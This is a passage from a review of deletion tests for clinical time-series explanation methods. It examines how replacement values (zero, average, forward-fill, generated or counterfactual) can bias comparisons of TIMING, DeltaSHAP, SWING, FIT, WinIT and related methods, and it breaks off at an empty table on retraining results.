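Some results also differed between the two papers under the same replacement rule. With zeros, Dynamask's comprehensiveness was −0.13 ± 0.4 in Enguehard's table and 0.61 ± 0.17 in the ContraLSP paper's. On the simulation where Enguehard measured a precision of 0.711 for Dynamask, Crabbé and van der Schaar had reported 0.88, and the ContraLSP paper reported 0.36. Implementation and tuning can evidently affect results as much as the choice between an average and zero. The two hospital tables agree for most other methods, but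 this confirms less than it seems to, because the ContraLSP experiments ran the comparison methods with code from Enguehard's library and from Dynamask.

### Occlusion and learned masks for circulatory failure

Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, argue for learned masks on different grounds. Their model predicts every five minutes whether a patient will develop circulatory failure within 12 hours. It reads 231 variables over seven days, or 465,696 cells per stay. They applied 14 explanation methods to two patients and inspected the attribution maps.

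They found two practical problems with occlusion. The user has to choose how long a stretch to hide, but nobody knows how long a warning sign lasts before circulatory failure. Using short stretches also makes the computation very slow. Feature ablation, which removes single cells, is impractical at this scale, and its maps looked like random noise. For several methods, including occlusion, attributions also changed sharply between predictions five minutes apart, even though the patient's condition had probably changed very little.

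Dynamask and ExtrMask produced smoother maps, with attributions that rose before the onset of failure. Yadav and Subbian favour ExtrMask's learned replacements over Dynamask's local averages because, as Enguehard also argued, a local average can't represent long-range patterns.

Smoothness makes a map easier to read, but it doesn't show that the model used the highlighted values. A network can react abruptly to one new laboratory result, and then a faithful map should change abruptly too. Yadav and Subbian ran no deletion test, and two patients are too few to estimate how often any method fails. They say their work is meant to help people develop and debug models, not to support bedside decisions.

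Yadav and Subbian also criticise explanations that let later observations affect the interpretation of earlier events. A deletion test that uses the patient's whole-stay average would have this problem for a model like theirs, which predicts throughout the stay, because the average includes later observations. Using an average of past values or the population mean from the training data would avoid it.

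## When an explanation and its test share a replacement value

Many explanation methods need their own replacement values, such as the baseline in Integrated Gradients or the learned replacements in ExtrMask. A deletion test that replaces inputs with zeros may therefore insert the same value that some of the methods used to compute their attributions. Those methods could score well partly because the values match.

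An invented model with two inputs shows how this can happen. The model adds a patient's standardised creatinine and heart rate, each with a weight of 1. Creatinine is now 3.0 standard deviations above the population mean and has averaged 2.8 above it over the stay. Heart rate is now 1.5 above its mean but has averaged only 0.2 above. For a weighted sum, Integrated Gradients scores each input as its weight times its difference from the baseline. With a baseline of zero, creatinine scores 3.0 and heart rate 1.5, so creatinine ranks first. With the patient's own averages as the baseline, creatinine scores 0.2 and heart rate 1.3, so heart rate ranks first.

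| Baseline in the explanation | Value it flags | Change when the test inserts zero | Change when the test inserts the patient's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Creatinine | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Patient's average | Heart rate | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Each explanation does better on the test that uses its own baseline, although both describe the model correctly. This must happen in an additive model, because the attribution and the test calculate the same difference. Neural networks are not additive, so only experiments can show how much sharing a baseline matters for them.

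### Integrated Gradients and TIMING

For a record $x$ and a baseline $b$, Integrated Gradients gives cell $i$ the score

$$(x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) note in *TIMING* that researchers typically use a zero baseline for time series. With this baseline, the method scales the patient's record up from all zeros in small steps, from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$. At each step, it measures how sensitive the output is to each cell. It then multiplies each cell's average sensitivity by the cell's value.

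Two properties of this calculation suit a deletion test that inserts zeros, even when the model is a neural network. A cell that already holds 0 always receives a score of 0, so the explanation never flags a cell that the test can't change. The scores also add up to $f(x) - f(0)$, the change the test would produce by replacing the whole record.

Jang and colleagues object to the zero baseline for other reasons. Scaling every value down together preserves the relationships between hours, so Integrated Gradients never measures the effect of breaking a pattern. The partly scaled records may also be unlike any in the training data. At each step, their method, TIMING, randomly picks 50 stretches of single variables, each 10 to 48 hours long, and leaves them at their original values while it scales the rest. A cell's score uses only the steps at which that cell was scaled. The scores no longer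 add up to a fixed difference. The scaled cells still move toward zero, however, so TIMING has the same replacement value as ordinary Integrated Gradients.

### Opposing effects that cancel

Jang and colleagues also criticise tests that remove all the top-ranked values at once. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.50 from three values. Value A raises the risk by 0.30, B lowers it by 0.28 and C raises it by 0.05. A good explanation ranks A first and B second. Removing both changes the predicted risk by only 0.02, to 0.48, because the two effects almost cancel. A worse explanation that ranks A first and C second scores better on the test because removing those two values changes the predicted risk by 0.35.

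Their alternative, the cumulative prediction difference (CPD), removes values one at a time and adds up the sizes of the changes:

$$\mathrm{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big\lVert F(x_k) - F(x_{k+1})\big\rVert_1.$$

Here $x_k$ is the record after the evaluator has removed the $k$ highest-ranked values, and $F$ lists the probability of every class. In the example, removing A and then B moves the risk from 0.50 to 0.20 to 0.48, a total movement of 0.58. Removing A and then C moves it from 0.50 to 0.20 to 0.15, a total of 0.35. With two classes the formula counts each movement twice, once for death and once for survival, so the CPDs are 1.16 and 0.70, and the better explanation now scores higher.

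Cancelling has a large effect on the MIMIC-III mortality task. Jang and colleagues ranked cells by Integrated Gradients in two ways, by the size of the score and by the signed score, which groups values that push the prediction the same way. When they removed 10% of cells, 97.4% of classifications stayed the same with the ranking by size, and 85.5% with the signed ranking. On the usual accuracy measure, where lower is better, the signed ranking beat ExtrMask (93.0%) and ContraLSP (98.1%) only because it put values with opposing effects last. On CPD with 50 removals, the signed ranking scored 0.248 and the ranking by size scored 0.342.

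CPD has its own weakness, which Jang and colleagues acknowledge. Alternating between removing values with positive and negative effects can inflate the score. Suppose a model starts at a risk of 0.50, and four values each shift the input to its sigmoid by 2, two upward and two downward. Removing both upward values first lowers the risk to 0.12 and then to 0.02, where further changes are small. Removing the downward values then returns it to 0.50, and the movements total 0.96. Alternating the removals keeps the risk moving between 0.50 and 0.12, for a total of 1.52. Both sequences remove the same four equally important values, so the difference comes entirely from the order. Jang and colleagues ask evaluators not to use the signs to arrange the order, but a method could produce an alternating order by chance.

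### TIMING's lead under averages and zeros

Jang and colleagues measured CPD on MIMIC-III after replacing 10% of cells, once with each patient's averages and once with zeros. The table gives means and standard errors over five rounds of cross-validation. TimeX++ trains a second, more interpretable network to imitate the model.

| Explanation method | CPD, averages | CPD, zeros |
|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.250 ± 0.015 | 0.597 ± 0.037 |
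| GradientSHAP | 0.250 ± 0.015 | 0.522 ± 0.038 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.243 ± 0.015 | 0.549 ± 0.039 |
| ExtrMask | 0.154 ± 0.008 | 0.305 ± 0.010 |
| Augmented occlusion | 0.127 ± 0.009 | 0.227 ± 0.017 |
| ContraLSP | 0.048 ± 0.003 | 0.051 ± 0.004 |
| TimeX++ | 0.017 ± 0.002 | 0.074 ± 0.006 |

TIMING ties with GradientSHAP when averages replace the removed values and leads only when zeros do. Its lead of 0.048 over Integrated Gradients with zeros is only slightly larger than either method's standard error. The methods explain the same models, so the difference between them may vary less from round to round than these errors suggest, but Jang and colleagues do not report the difference for each round. The bottom of the table gives clearer evidence that the replacement rule can reverse a ranking. ContraLSP is well ahead of TimeX++ with averages but behind it with zeros, and both gaps are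 several times the standard errors.

Some of this pattern fits the idea that the test favours explanations that share its replacement value. Switching from averages to zeros multiplies TIMING's score by 2.4 and that of Integrated Gradients by 2.3. The score of augmented occlusion, which takes its replacements from other patients, rises by a factor of only 1.8. But TimeX++ gains the most, by a factor of 4.4, and Jang and colleagues describe nothing that ties it to zero. Zeros also remove more information than averages do, so a method that finds persistently abnormal values should score higher after the switch even if it used a different replacement value itself.

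The data preparation could add a mechanical advantage for Integrated Gradients and TIMING. Jang and colleagues filled all missing entries with a single constant, which they do not specify. If it was 0 on the standardised scale, most laboratory cells already held 0 before the test. Integrated Gradients and TIMING could never flag those cells, while a method that learns a mask could, but flagging them would not improve its score because replacing 0 with 0 changes nothing.

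TIMING's results on other data make it unlikely that its success depends entirely on zero replacement. On simulated boiler faults, it scored 1.259 ± 0.065 with average replacement, far above the 0.759 ± 0.053 of Integrated Gradients. On Wafer (sensor readings from chip manufacturing) and Freezer (the power use of household freezers), each method's score is identical under zero and average replacement. Jang and colleagues do not explain this, but the likely reason is that each series was standardised separately. Its average is then 0, so both rules insert the same number. These two data sets therefore can't show whether a ranking depends on the choice between the two rules.

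### ContraLSP's best and worst scores

When cells are replaced with zeros, ContraLSP has the best accuracy score of the 14 methods that Jang and colleagues compared, but also the lowest, and therefore worst, CPD. Replacing the 20% of cells it ranks highest changes 7.9% of classifications, compared with 2.6% for Integrated Gradients. But its CPD over 50 removals is 0.013 ± 0.001, compared with 0.342 ± 0.021 for Integrated Gradients. The contrast is greater on a convolutional network, where replacing ContraLSP's top 20% changes 41.7% of classifications and its CPD is again the lowest of the methods compared.

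Jang and colleagues attribute such contrasts to whether the effects of values cancel when the evaluator removes them together. They argue that methods that learn masks tend to give zero importance to values that count against the prediction. The values these methods flag therefore all push the prediction in the same direction, so many small effects add up when those values are removed together.

The two tests also differ in size. This version of the data has 1,536 cells per patient, so a 20% test removes about 307 and the CPD test removes 50. With 10% removed, ContraLSP changes 1.9% of classifications. Its CPD at that point is 0.051, so the prediction can have moved by at most 0.051 on average, because the sum of the steps can't be smaller than the distance from start to finish. At 20%, the probability of the predicted class has fallen by 0.127 on average. If both tests used the same ranking,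 the cells in ContraLSP's second tenth must affect the prediction more than those in its first, which is a fault in the ordering that cancelling doesn't explain. ContraLSP may give many cells nearly equal scores, making their order close to arbitrary.

A method with a low CPD may still find the right cells. On a simulation in which the informative variable switches over time, ContraLSP had the highest recall, 0.851 against 0.434 for TIMING, but its CPD was lower, 0.158 against 0.208. Jang and colleagues correctly point out that a trained model need not rely on the cells that generated the labels, so we can't use either result to confirm the other.

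### DeltaSHAP: forward-fill in the explanation and the test

*DeltaSHAP* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) uses forward-fill both to compute explanations and to test them. The method explains how much the newest measurements changed the prediction of a model that updates a patient's risk every hour.

1. Take all the measurements from the latest hour out of the record, forward-fill the gaps and run the model. The difference from the actual prediction is the change to explain.
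2. Restore the measurements one at a time in a random order, and record how much each one moves the prediction.
3. Repeat with 25 random orders and average the results for each measurement. This approximates its Shapley value, a way of sharing a total among contributors that comes from game theory.
4. Rescale the averages so that they add up to the change.

Kim and colleagues give three reasons for using forward-fill. It matches the preprocessing, so the altered record is what the model would have received if staff had not taken the measurement. It should reduce the problem of out-of-distribution inputs. It also takes little compute because it needs no generative model. In the main comparison, DeltaSHAP took 0.02 seconds per batch, Integrated Gradients took 0.04 and augmented occlusion took 39.62. The ablation, however, lists 0.05 seconds for DeltaSHAP with the same settings.

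The deletion test forward-fills up to a quarter of the latest hour's measurements, starting with the highest-ranked. Kim and colleagues average the CPD over one removal, two removals and so on, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking. They do the same for changes in AUC and in the area under the precision-recall curve, which mainly reflects performance on the rare positive cases. They also test removing the lowest-ranked variables, which should have little effect.

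The table compares DeltaSHAP on an LSTM with whichever other method did best on each score. The MIMIC-III task is to predict death within 24 hours, and the PhysioNet 2019 task is to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, within 12 hours. All scores are multiplied by 10,000.

| Score | DeltaSHAP, MIMIC-III | Best other, MIMIC-III | DeltaSHAP, PhysioNet | Best other, PhysioNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
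| Prediction change, top removed (higher is better) | 22.59 | 13.95 (DeepLIFT) | 3.68 | 3.27 (augmented occlusion) |
| AUC change, top removed (higher) | 395.1 | 407.7 (FIT) | 219.1 | 208.8 (FIT) |
| Precision-recall change, top removed (higher) | 1,558 | 1,408 (Integrated Gradients) | 22.5 | 24.2 (augmented occlusion) |
| Prediction change, bottom removed (lower) | 3.04 | 14.14 (feature occlusion) | 0.89 | 1.03 (augmented occlusion) |
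| AUC change, bottom removed (lower) | 65.1 | 84.9 (FIT) | 8.5 | 24.6 (augmented occlusion) |
| Precision-recall change, bottom removed (lower) | 243 | 421 (Integrated Gradients) | 0.25 | 1.43 (augmented occlusion) |

Some comparison methods beat DeltaSHAP on some measures, although Kim and colleagues state that it consistently outperforms all of them. On MIMIC-III, FIT, Integrated Gradients (404.2) and DeepLIFT (402.7) have a larger AUC change. On PhysioNet, augmented occlusion and FIT have a larger precision-recall change, and their lead of about 1.7 is well outside the standard errors. DeltaSHAP's biggest advantages on MIMIC-III are on prediction change, the quantity it calculates. Every altered record in the test contains some of the latest measurements and forward-filled values for the rest. DeltaSHAP computes its attributions by running the model on the same kind of record, so the test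 largely checks whether it did that calculation correctly.

DeltaSHAP also gives a score of zero to variables that nobody measured in the latest hour. Forward-fill leaves those variables unchanged, so ranking them highly does not help a method in the test. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline can give a high score to a lactate result carried over from the morning, because the model may well depend on it. Kim and colleagues do not mention restricting the comparison methods to new measurements. If they did not, some of those methods' top-ranked removals changed nothing. The effect would be stronger in the test of low-ranked variables, where the number removed equals the number of unmeasured variables plus a quarter of the measured ones. DeltaSHAP would remove the unmeasured variables first, which changes nothing. A method that ranked carried values above new ones would have to remove more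 of the new ones. This may explain much of the gap between 3.04 and 14.14.

The ablation in the same paper gives the most direct evidence on matching replacement values. Kim and colleagues changed DeltaSHAP's replacement value from forward-fill to zero but kept forward-fill in the test.

| Value inside DeltaSHAP | Prediction change, forward-fill test | Prediction change, zero test |
|---|---|---|
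| Forward-fill | 22.58 | Not reported |
| Zero | 8.49 | Not reported |

The score fell by 62%. With zeros as its internal replacement value, DeltaSHAP would have outranked only two of the eight comparison methods, LIME and GradientSHAP. Using one random order instead of 25 lowered the score only to 22.14. On this test, the replacement value mattered far more than how accurately the method estimated Shapley values.

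Kim and colleagues take the result as support for forward-fill. But the result would be just as likely if forward-fill were no better than zero and the method did best when its replacement value matched the test's. The missing column, which would test both versions with zero replacement, could separate these explanations. If the forward-fill version also did better there, that would suggest it identifies influential measurements better in general. If the zero version did better, the ablation would mostly show the effect of matching.

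### Delta-XAI's three rules

*Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) adapted 14 existing methods to explain the change in a prediction between two times. It also compared three replacement rules on MIMIC-III, using attributions from SWING, a new method it introduced. The out-of-distribution score in the table is the error of a generative model that predicts values from the rest of the record, so a high score means the replacements are unexpected.

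| Replacement rule | Out-of-distribution score | CPD × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-fill | 0.093 | 12.98 |
| Average | 0.222 | 14.85 |
| Zero | 0.840 | 28.12 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that zeros and averages exaggerate changes in the prediction, and they use forward-fill for the rest of their evaluation. The scores show that forward-filled values are less surprising, but not that surprise caused the larger CPDs. Zeros also remove a patient's persistent abnormalities, which forward-fill preserves. A replacement can look realistic without removing any information, as one identical to the original would.

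The comparison of replacement rules covers only SWING, so it can't show whether the methods would rank the same under each rule. Every ranking in the paper comes from forward-fill tests. In the main MIMIC-III comparison, SWING had a CPD of 23.87, WinIT 19.64, TIMING 14.99, Integrated Gradients 13.42 and ContraLSP 12.88. SWING's score there is nearly twice its forward-fill score of 12.98 in the comparison of rules, so the two experiments must have differed in some setting that the paper does not describe.

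ContraLSP and Integrated Gradients have similar scores here, but in Jang and colleagues' test with zeros, Integrated Gradients scored 26 times as high as ContraLSP. The replacement rule is only one of several possible causes of the much narrower gap, because one experiment tests explanations of changes in an LSTM's hourly predictions and the other tests explanations of a GRU's single prediction.

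SWING's replacement value is also close to the test's. SWING is a version of Integrated Gradients whose baseline is the patient's record shifted back in time. When it explains the change over one hour, the baseline for each cell in the current record is the same variable's value one or two hours earlier. Forward-fill also inserts the previous value. The setup is similar to DeltaSHAP's, although Kim and colleagues present the shifted baseline as a way to keep the calculation close to realistic records.

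Their results over a longer interval show that a match does not guarantee the best score. For changes over 24 hours, TIMING reached a CPD of 58.83 under forward-fill, compared with 45.75 for ordinary Integrated Gradients and 41.07 for SWING. SWING remained clearly best when Kim and colleagues removed low-ranked cells, with a change of 60.29 against 97.93 for TIMING. The result is not a clean counterexample, because the match is looser over this interval, with some of SWING's baselines lying 25 hours in the past.

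*AdaptiveDeltaXAI* (Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues, 2026) later tested SWING outside medicine, comparing five attribution methods on 50 temperature predictions from simulated data-centre sensors. Its deletion test did not support SWING's superiority. The data and model were very different from those in a hospital, so this result is a reason to doubt that SWING's lead is general, but not evidence that the clinical results were biased towards it.

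### Crossing the two choices

To detect favouritism, an evaluator has to vary the value inside the explanation and the value in the test, and score every combination. If $S(a,b)$ is the score of an explanation that uses value $a$ in a test that uses value $b$, then favouritism between zero and the patient's average appears as

$$\big[S(\text{zero},\text{zero}) - S(\text{average},\text{zero})\big] - \big[S(\text{zero},\text{average}) - S(\text{average},\text{average})\big].$$

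For the creatinine and heart rate example, this is $(3.0 - 1.5) - (0.2 - 1.3) = 2.6$. A result near zero would mean that neither explanation gained from matching. The evaluator would also need to put the two tests on a common scale, for example by dividing each score by that of a random ranking. Otherwise, a rule that produces larger changes would widen every gap. In a smaller test with 50 removals, TIMING's lead over Integrated Gradients grew from 0.005 with average replacement to 0.024 with zero replacement. But scores generally doubled, which alone would have raised the lead to about 0.010.

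None of the clinical papers discussed here crosses the two choices completely.

| Experiment | Value inside the explanation | Value in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues, TIMING | Each method keeps its own | Average, zero |
| Kim and colleagues, DeltaSHAP ablation | Forward-fill, zero | Forward-fill |
| Kim and colleagues, comparison of rules | SWING's earlier record | Zero, average, forward-fill |
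| Kim and colleagues, SWING ablation | Zero, several earlier records | Forward-fill |
| Enguehard, ExtrMask | Population mean, learned values | Average, zero |

Enguehard's experiment comes closest to testing whether a shared replacement value favours an explanation, and it gives no sign that it does. The version of ExtrMask that always inserts the population mean did slightly worse than the learned version, even in the test with zeros, which matched the mean version's replacement value. But training also pulled the learned replacements toward zero, so the two versions used fairly similar values. When Enguehard weakened that pull, the score fell, but he measured it only with zeros, so the drop could reflect either a poorer match with the test or a poorer explanation.

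An explanation method can share a replacement value with the test and still score poorly. Kim and colleagues list LIME, DeepLIFT and feature occlusion among the methods that commonly use zeros. In Jang and colleagues' zero-replacement test with 50 removals, these methods scored 0.071, 0.142 and 0.016, respectively, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.342. Any benefit from sharing a value would go to methods that are already sensitive to what the model uses.

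Integrated Gradients would be the easiest method to use in a crossed experiment, because the evaluator can change its baseline and leave everything else alone. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) already varies the baseline, using both zeros and random noise for a model that detects depression from brain recordings. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) cites a paper on image models by Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff about "decoupling" the deletion test from the way an explanation hides pixels. Image researchers may therefore have used a crossed design, even though the clinical papers don't.

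### When a matching value is the right one

Evaluators can defend using the same replacement value in the explanation and the test if that value defines the question. If a doctor asks what the latest blood results added to a patient's risk, forward-fill gives the right comparison. Using zeros in the explanation would answer a different question, and using them in the test would cause a correct explanation to be scored as wrong.

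In a close parallel from finance, *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients to two runs of a forecasting model. It uses the earlier run's inputs as the baseline, so the attributions add up exactly to the difference between the two forecasts. A baseline unrelated to the earlier run would not improve that explanation.

This defence supports DeltaSHAP as a method better than it supports the comparison with other methods. If the aim is to explain what changed since the last hour, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline isn't designed for that, and its lower score doesn't show that it describes the model badly. A fairer comparison would give the same forward-filled record to every method that accepts a baseline. Any remaining lead for DeltaSHAP would then come from how it divides the change among interacting measurements.

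The defence also requires the evaluator to choose the question before seeing the scores. Zero suits the question of why a patient's risk differs from that of an average intensive care patient, and doctors may prefer a medically chosen baseline to either zero or the last value. An evaluator who tries several values and reports the one that favours a new method can always find a question to justify that value afterwards.

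## Making the altered record realistic

An evaluator who has chosen a replacement value to suit the question still has to consider whether the altered record resembles a real patient. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 210/130, where 210 is the systolic pressure, when the heart contracts, and 130 is the diastolic pressure, between beats. A deletion test replaces the systolic value with the population mean, 120. Readings of 120 and 130 are each possible, but no patient has a systolic pressure below the diastolic one. Such a record can easily arise in practice, because Tonekaboni and colleagues give their model systolic, diastolic and mean pressure as separate variables.

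The training data contain no such patient, so training did not constrain the network's prediction for one. The test could therefore count an arbitrary response as evidence that the systolic reading mattered. This is the out-of-distribution objection to fixed replacement values.

A hypothetical model shows how large the error can be. It has learned that a small gap between the two pressures is dangerous, as it can be when the heart pumps too little blood with each beat. It predicts a risk of $\sigma(2 - \text{gap}/10)$.

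| Replacement for the systolic value | Systolic | Gap | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original record) | 210 | 80 | 0.002 |
| Population mean | 120 | −10 | 0.953 |
| Previous hour's value | 170 | 40 | 0.119 |
| Typical value for a diastolic pressure of 130 | 200 | 70 | 0.007 |

Replacement with the population mean can change a patient's predicted risk of death from almost zero to almost certain. If the smallest gap in the training data was 20 mmHg, the model is extrapolating for any smaller gap. Another network could fit every real patient equally well but level off at a risk of 0.5 for smaller gaps. The same explanation would then get about half the score on the test.

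### Random draws

Feature occlusion replaces values with random draws from a uniform distribution, so extreme values are as likely as common ones. Tonekaboni and colleagues introduced augmented feature occlusion to avoid such out-of-distribution samples.

In their spike simulation, drawing replacement values from the data instead of uniform noise raised the score for singling out the correct cells from 0.894 to 0.932. When Leung and colleagues repeated the simulation, the increase was much larger, from 0.187 to 0.944, although the score with uniform noise varied by ±0.332. In the more complex state simulation, both versions scored below 0.03 in both papers. Realistic single values therefore help in some settings but don't make occlusion reliable.

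The augmented version also ignores the rest of the patient's record. For the patient with a diastolic pressure of 130, most systolic values drawn from other patients would be below 130, so most of the altered records would still be impossible.

### Generating a value for this patient

FIT and WinIT instead train a generative model to propose values that suit the patient's history. FIT keeps the value it is scoring and replaces the other variables in that hour. It estimates

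$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(h_t,\ x_{t,i},\ \hat{x}_{t,-i})\big], \qquad \hat{x}_{t,-i} \sim p(x_{t,-i} \mid h_t,\ x_{t,i}),$$

where $h_t$ is the record before hour $t$, $x_{t,i}$ is the scored value and $-i$ stands for all the other variables. WinIT removes the variable it is scoring, from hour $a$ to hour $b$, and keeps the real values of the others:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(h_a,\ x_{a:b,-i},\ \hat{x}_{a:b,i})\big], \qquad \hat{x}_{a:b,i} \sim p(x_{a:b,i} \mid h_a).$$

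Both methods approximate the expectation by averaging the model's outputs over several draws. WinIT uses three draws because Leung and colleagues found that more made little difference.

FIT's generator takes the kept variable's current value into account, while WinIT's uses only the past. For the blood pressure patient, suppose a generator expects a systolic pressure of 170 and a diastolic pressure of 105 from the past alone. Its standard deviations are 15 and 10, and the correlation between the two pressures is 0.8. Using only the past, it draws systolic values around 170. If it also uses the current diastolic pressure of 130, the centre of the draws moves to

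$$170 + 0.8 \times \frac{15}{10} \times (130 - 105) = 200,$$

and the standard deviation shrinks from 15 to 9. The altered record is now much more realistic. But the past-only draw lowers the systolic pressure by 40 mmHg on average, and the draw that uses the diastolic pressure lowers it by only 10.

Leung and colleagues write WinIT's expectation as the model's prediction given the other variables' current values. This is exact only if those values add no information about the removed variable beyond what past values provide, which is false for blood pressures. WinIT's altered records can therefore combine values that are unlikely to occur together, though less often than records that use a population mean as the replacement.

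### When a realistic value restores the information

A generator that replaces deleted values accurately can hide a variable's importance in a deletion test. Laboratories calculate the anion gap by subtracting chloride and bicarbonate from sodium (some also add potassium), and Tonekaboni and colleagues' data include all of these variables. Suppose sodium is 140, chloride 104 and bicarbonate 24, which gives an anion gap of 12. If an evaluator removes only sodium, a perfect generator would add the other three values and put back 140. The prediction would not change, so the test would give sodium a score of zero even if the model depended on it heavily.

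FIT can make the opposite error because it keeps the scored value and generates the rest. Suppose a model uses only diastolic pressure. When FIT scores systolic pressure, it keeps the 210, and the generator above produces a diastolic pressure of about 126, close to the true 130. The prediction then stays close to the original, so FIT gives systolic pressure a high score even though the model never uses it.

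Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2024), in *CausalConceptTS*, gave up some realism to avoid this problem. They replaced segments of time series, including electrocardiograms (ECGs), with samples from a diffusion model, which turns noise into data in many small steps. When scoring a single channel, they did not let the model use the other channels' values at the same moment. This restriction matters a great deal in ECGs because some channels are exact combinations of others.

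Their main method uses two generators, one trained on patients with the condition and one trained on a reference class, usually healthy people. It compares the classifier's average output after each generator has filled in the segment. They compared this with using a generator trained on everyone. In weather data used to predict droughts, precipitation had the largest positive effect with the two class-specific generators but a negative effect with the general one, so the choice between realistic replacements can change even the direction of an effect.

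### Errors and cost of generators

When Tonekaboni and colleagues replaced FIT's generator with mean imputation, FIT's AUC for finding the correct cells in simulated data fell to 0.48, which is about chance and lower than with carry-forward. However, the simulated series came from Gaussian distributions, which the generator also produces, so the test was close to ideal for the generator.

In hospital tables, a forward-filled laboratory result usually stays exactly the same from one hour to the next and then jumps, a pattern that a Gaussian generator can't represent. It would typically produce a value slightly different from the last one, which almost never happens in the training data. WinIT's generator also draws each hour of a window independently once it has predicted the averages, so it would replace a removed stretch of laboratory results with small random fluctuations. A network that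 has learned to recognise exact repeats could respond to those fluctuations.

Averaging the outputs before comparing them with the original can also hide an effect. If the original risk is 0.3 and two draws give 0.1 and 0.5, the average is 0.3 and WinIT's difference is zero. Averaging the absolute differences instead would give 0.2.

Generators are also slow. FIT took 353 seconds to score 200 patients from MIMIC-III, compared with 126 for Integrated Gradients and 5 for DeepLIFT. Kim and colleagues gave long computation time as one reason for using forward-fill in DeltaSHAP.

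Both FIT and WinIT use generated values only to compute attributions, and their creators carried values forward in the hospital deletion tests. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) objects to using generators in the evaluation itself, because the evaluator loses precise control over what the test changes. This is a serious problem for comparing methods, because a low score could mean that the explanation was wrong, that the generator restored the information, or that the generator made a poor guess, and the score alone can't show which.

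### A medically normal reference

Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, argue that an all-zero input represents absence poorly in medicine. In a scan, zero can represent air. In manometry, which measures pressure along the oesophagus while a patient swallows, low pressure can itself be the disease. If the baseline is also zero, Integrated Gradients gives no credit to the region where normal pressure is missing.

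Zero can still be the right replacement when it has a suitable meaning. *Identification of critical brain regions for autism diagnosis from fMRI data* uses correlations between brain regions as inputs and replaces removed inputs with 0, because a correlation of 0 means no linear relationship. This reasoning doesn't apply to raw blood pressure values.

Geiger and colleagues use a counterfactual baseline, an altered version of the same patient's image that the classifier considers normal. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it, produces the counterfactual in four steps:

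1. Encode the patient's image.
2. Adjust the code to make the classifier more confident that the reconstructed image is normal.
3. Stop when that confidence reaches a chosen threshold.
4. Decode the result and use it as the baseline for Integrated Gradients.

They tested this on 80 manometry recordings, 263 chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung and 277 brain scans showing tumours, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly. The table gives the AUC for overlap with a marked region of disease, which is the chance that a pixel inside the region has a higher attribution than one outside it.

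| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| All ones | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Average over 50 training images | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| One counterfactual | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Average over 50 counterfactuals | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

The counterfactuals help most in manometry, where absent pressure is often a sign of disease. The share of attribution outside the marked region also fell there, from 0.85 with zeros to 0.73 with one counterfactual. On chest X-rays, an all-ones image did slightly better on AUC, and Geiger and colleagues report that the generator sometimes failed to produce realistic counterfactuals. Averaging over 50 counterfactuals still gave the lowest share of attribution outside the region, 0.86 against 0.92 with zeros.

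Overlap with a doctor's markings measures whether an explanation looks medically sensible, but a correct explanation should point elsewhere if the classifier relied on something else in the image. Geiger and colleagues therefore also ran deletion tests with five replacements: the image's mean, a blurred copy, the counterfactual, a blurred counterfactual, and the average healthy training image. Explanations with counterfactual baselines were consistently among the best. The results with the mean and the blur are more convincing, because the counterfactual replacement favours an explanation that used the same counterfactual. It also guarantees a large change in the classifier's output if enough of the image is replaced, since the generator kept adjusting the counterfactual until the classifier labelled it normal.

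In intensive care, the simplest equivalent would be to insert a healthy laboratory value instead of the population mean. In the earlier lactate model, an explanation that flagged a steady lactate of 2.0 would then get some credit, because replacing it with a healthy 1.0 would lower the risk from 0.119 to 0.047. But flagging a lactate that is already 1.0 would get no credit.

A full counterfactual is harder to define for mortality because many survivors are very ill during their stay, so a survivor's record is not necessarily normal. Geiger and colleagues evaluated only patients with disease, but most patients in the mortality benchmarks survive, and it is unclear what reference to use for a patient predicted to survive.

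### Retraining the model after removal

Retraining accepts the altered records as they are and adapts a model to them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced this test as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute attributions for every training and test example.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of each example with a fixed value.
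3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training data.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test data, and compare this with the result of removing inputs at random.

Their image experiments show that a test without retraining can be very misleading. A network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the mean. A new network trained on such images reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still held enough information to classify most of them, and most of the original fall came from the first network's unfamiliarity with such images.

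Hooker and colleagues also built a small data set in which only 4 of 16 inputs mattered, then ranked the inputs in the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even though the first 12 inputs removed were useless. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until they began removing the useful inputs.

#### Retraining on intensive care data

Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, applied ROAR to clinical time series from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. They predicted death in hospital for 43,005 stays, using 164 variables over 24 hours. They replaced between 10% and 100% of each patient's cells with the training mean, retrained the model at each level, and calculated the area under the curve of model AUC against the share of cells replaced. This area is roughly the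 average AUC across all levels, so a lower value indicates a better explanation.

| Ranking | LSTM | Temporal convolutional network | Transformer | IMV-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
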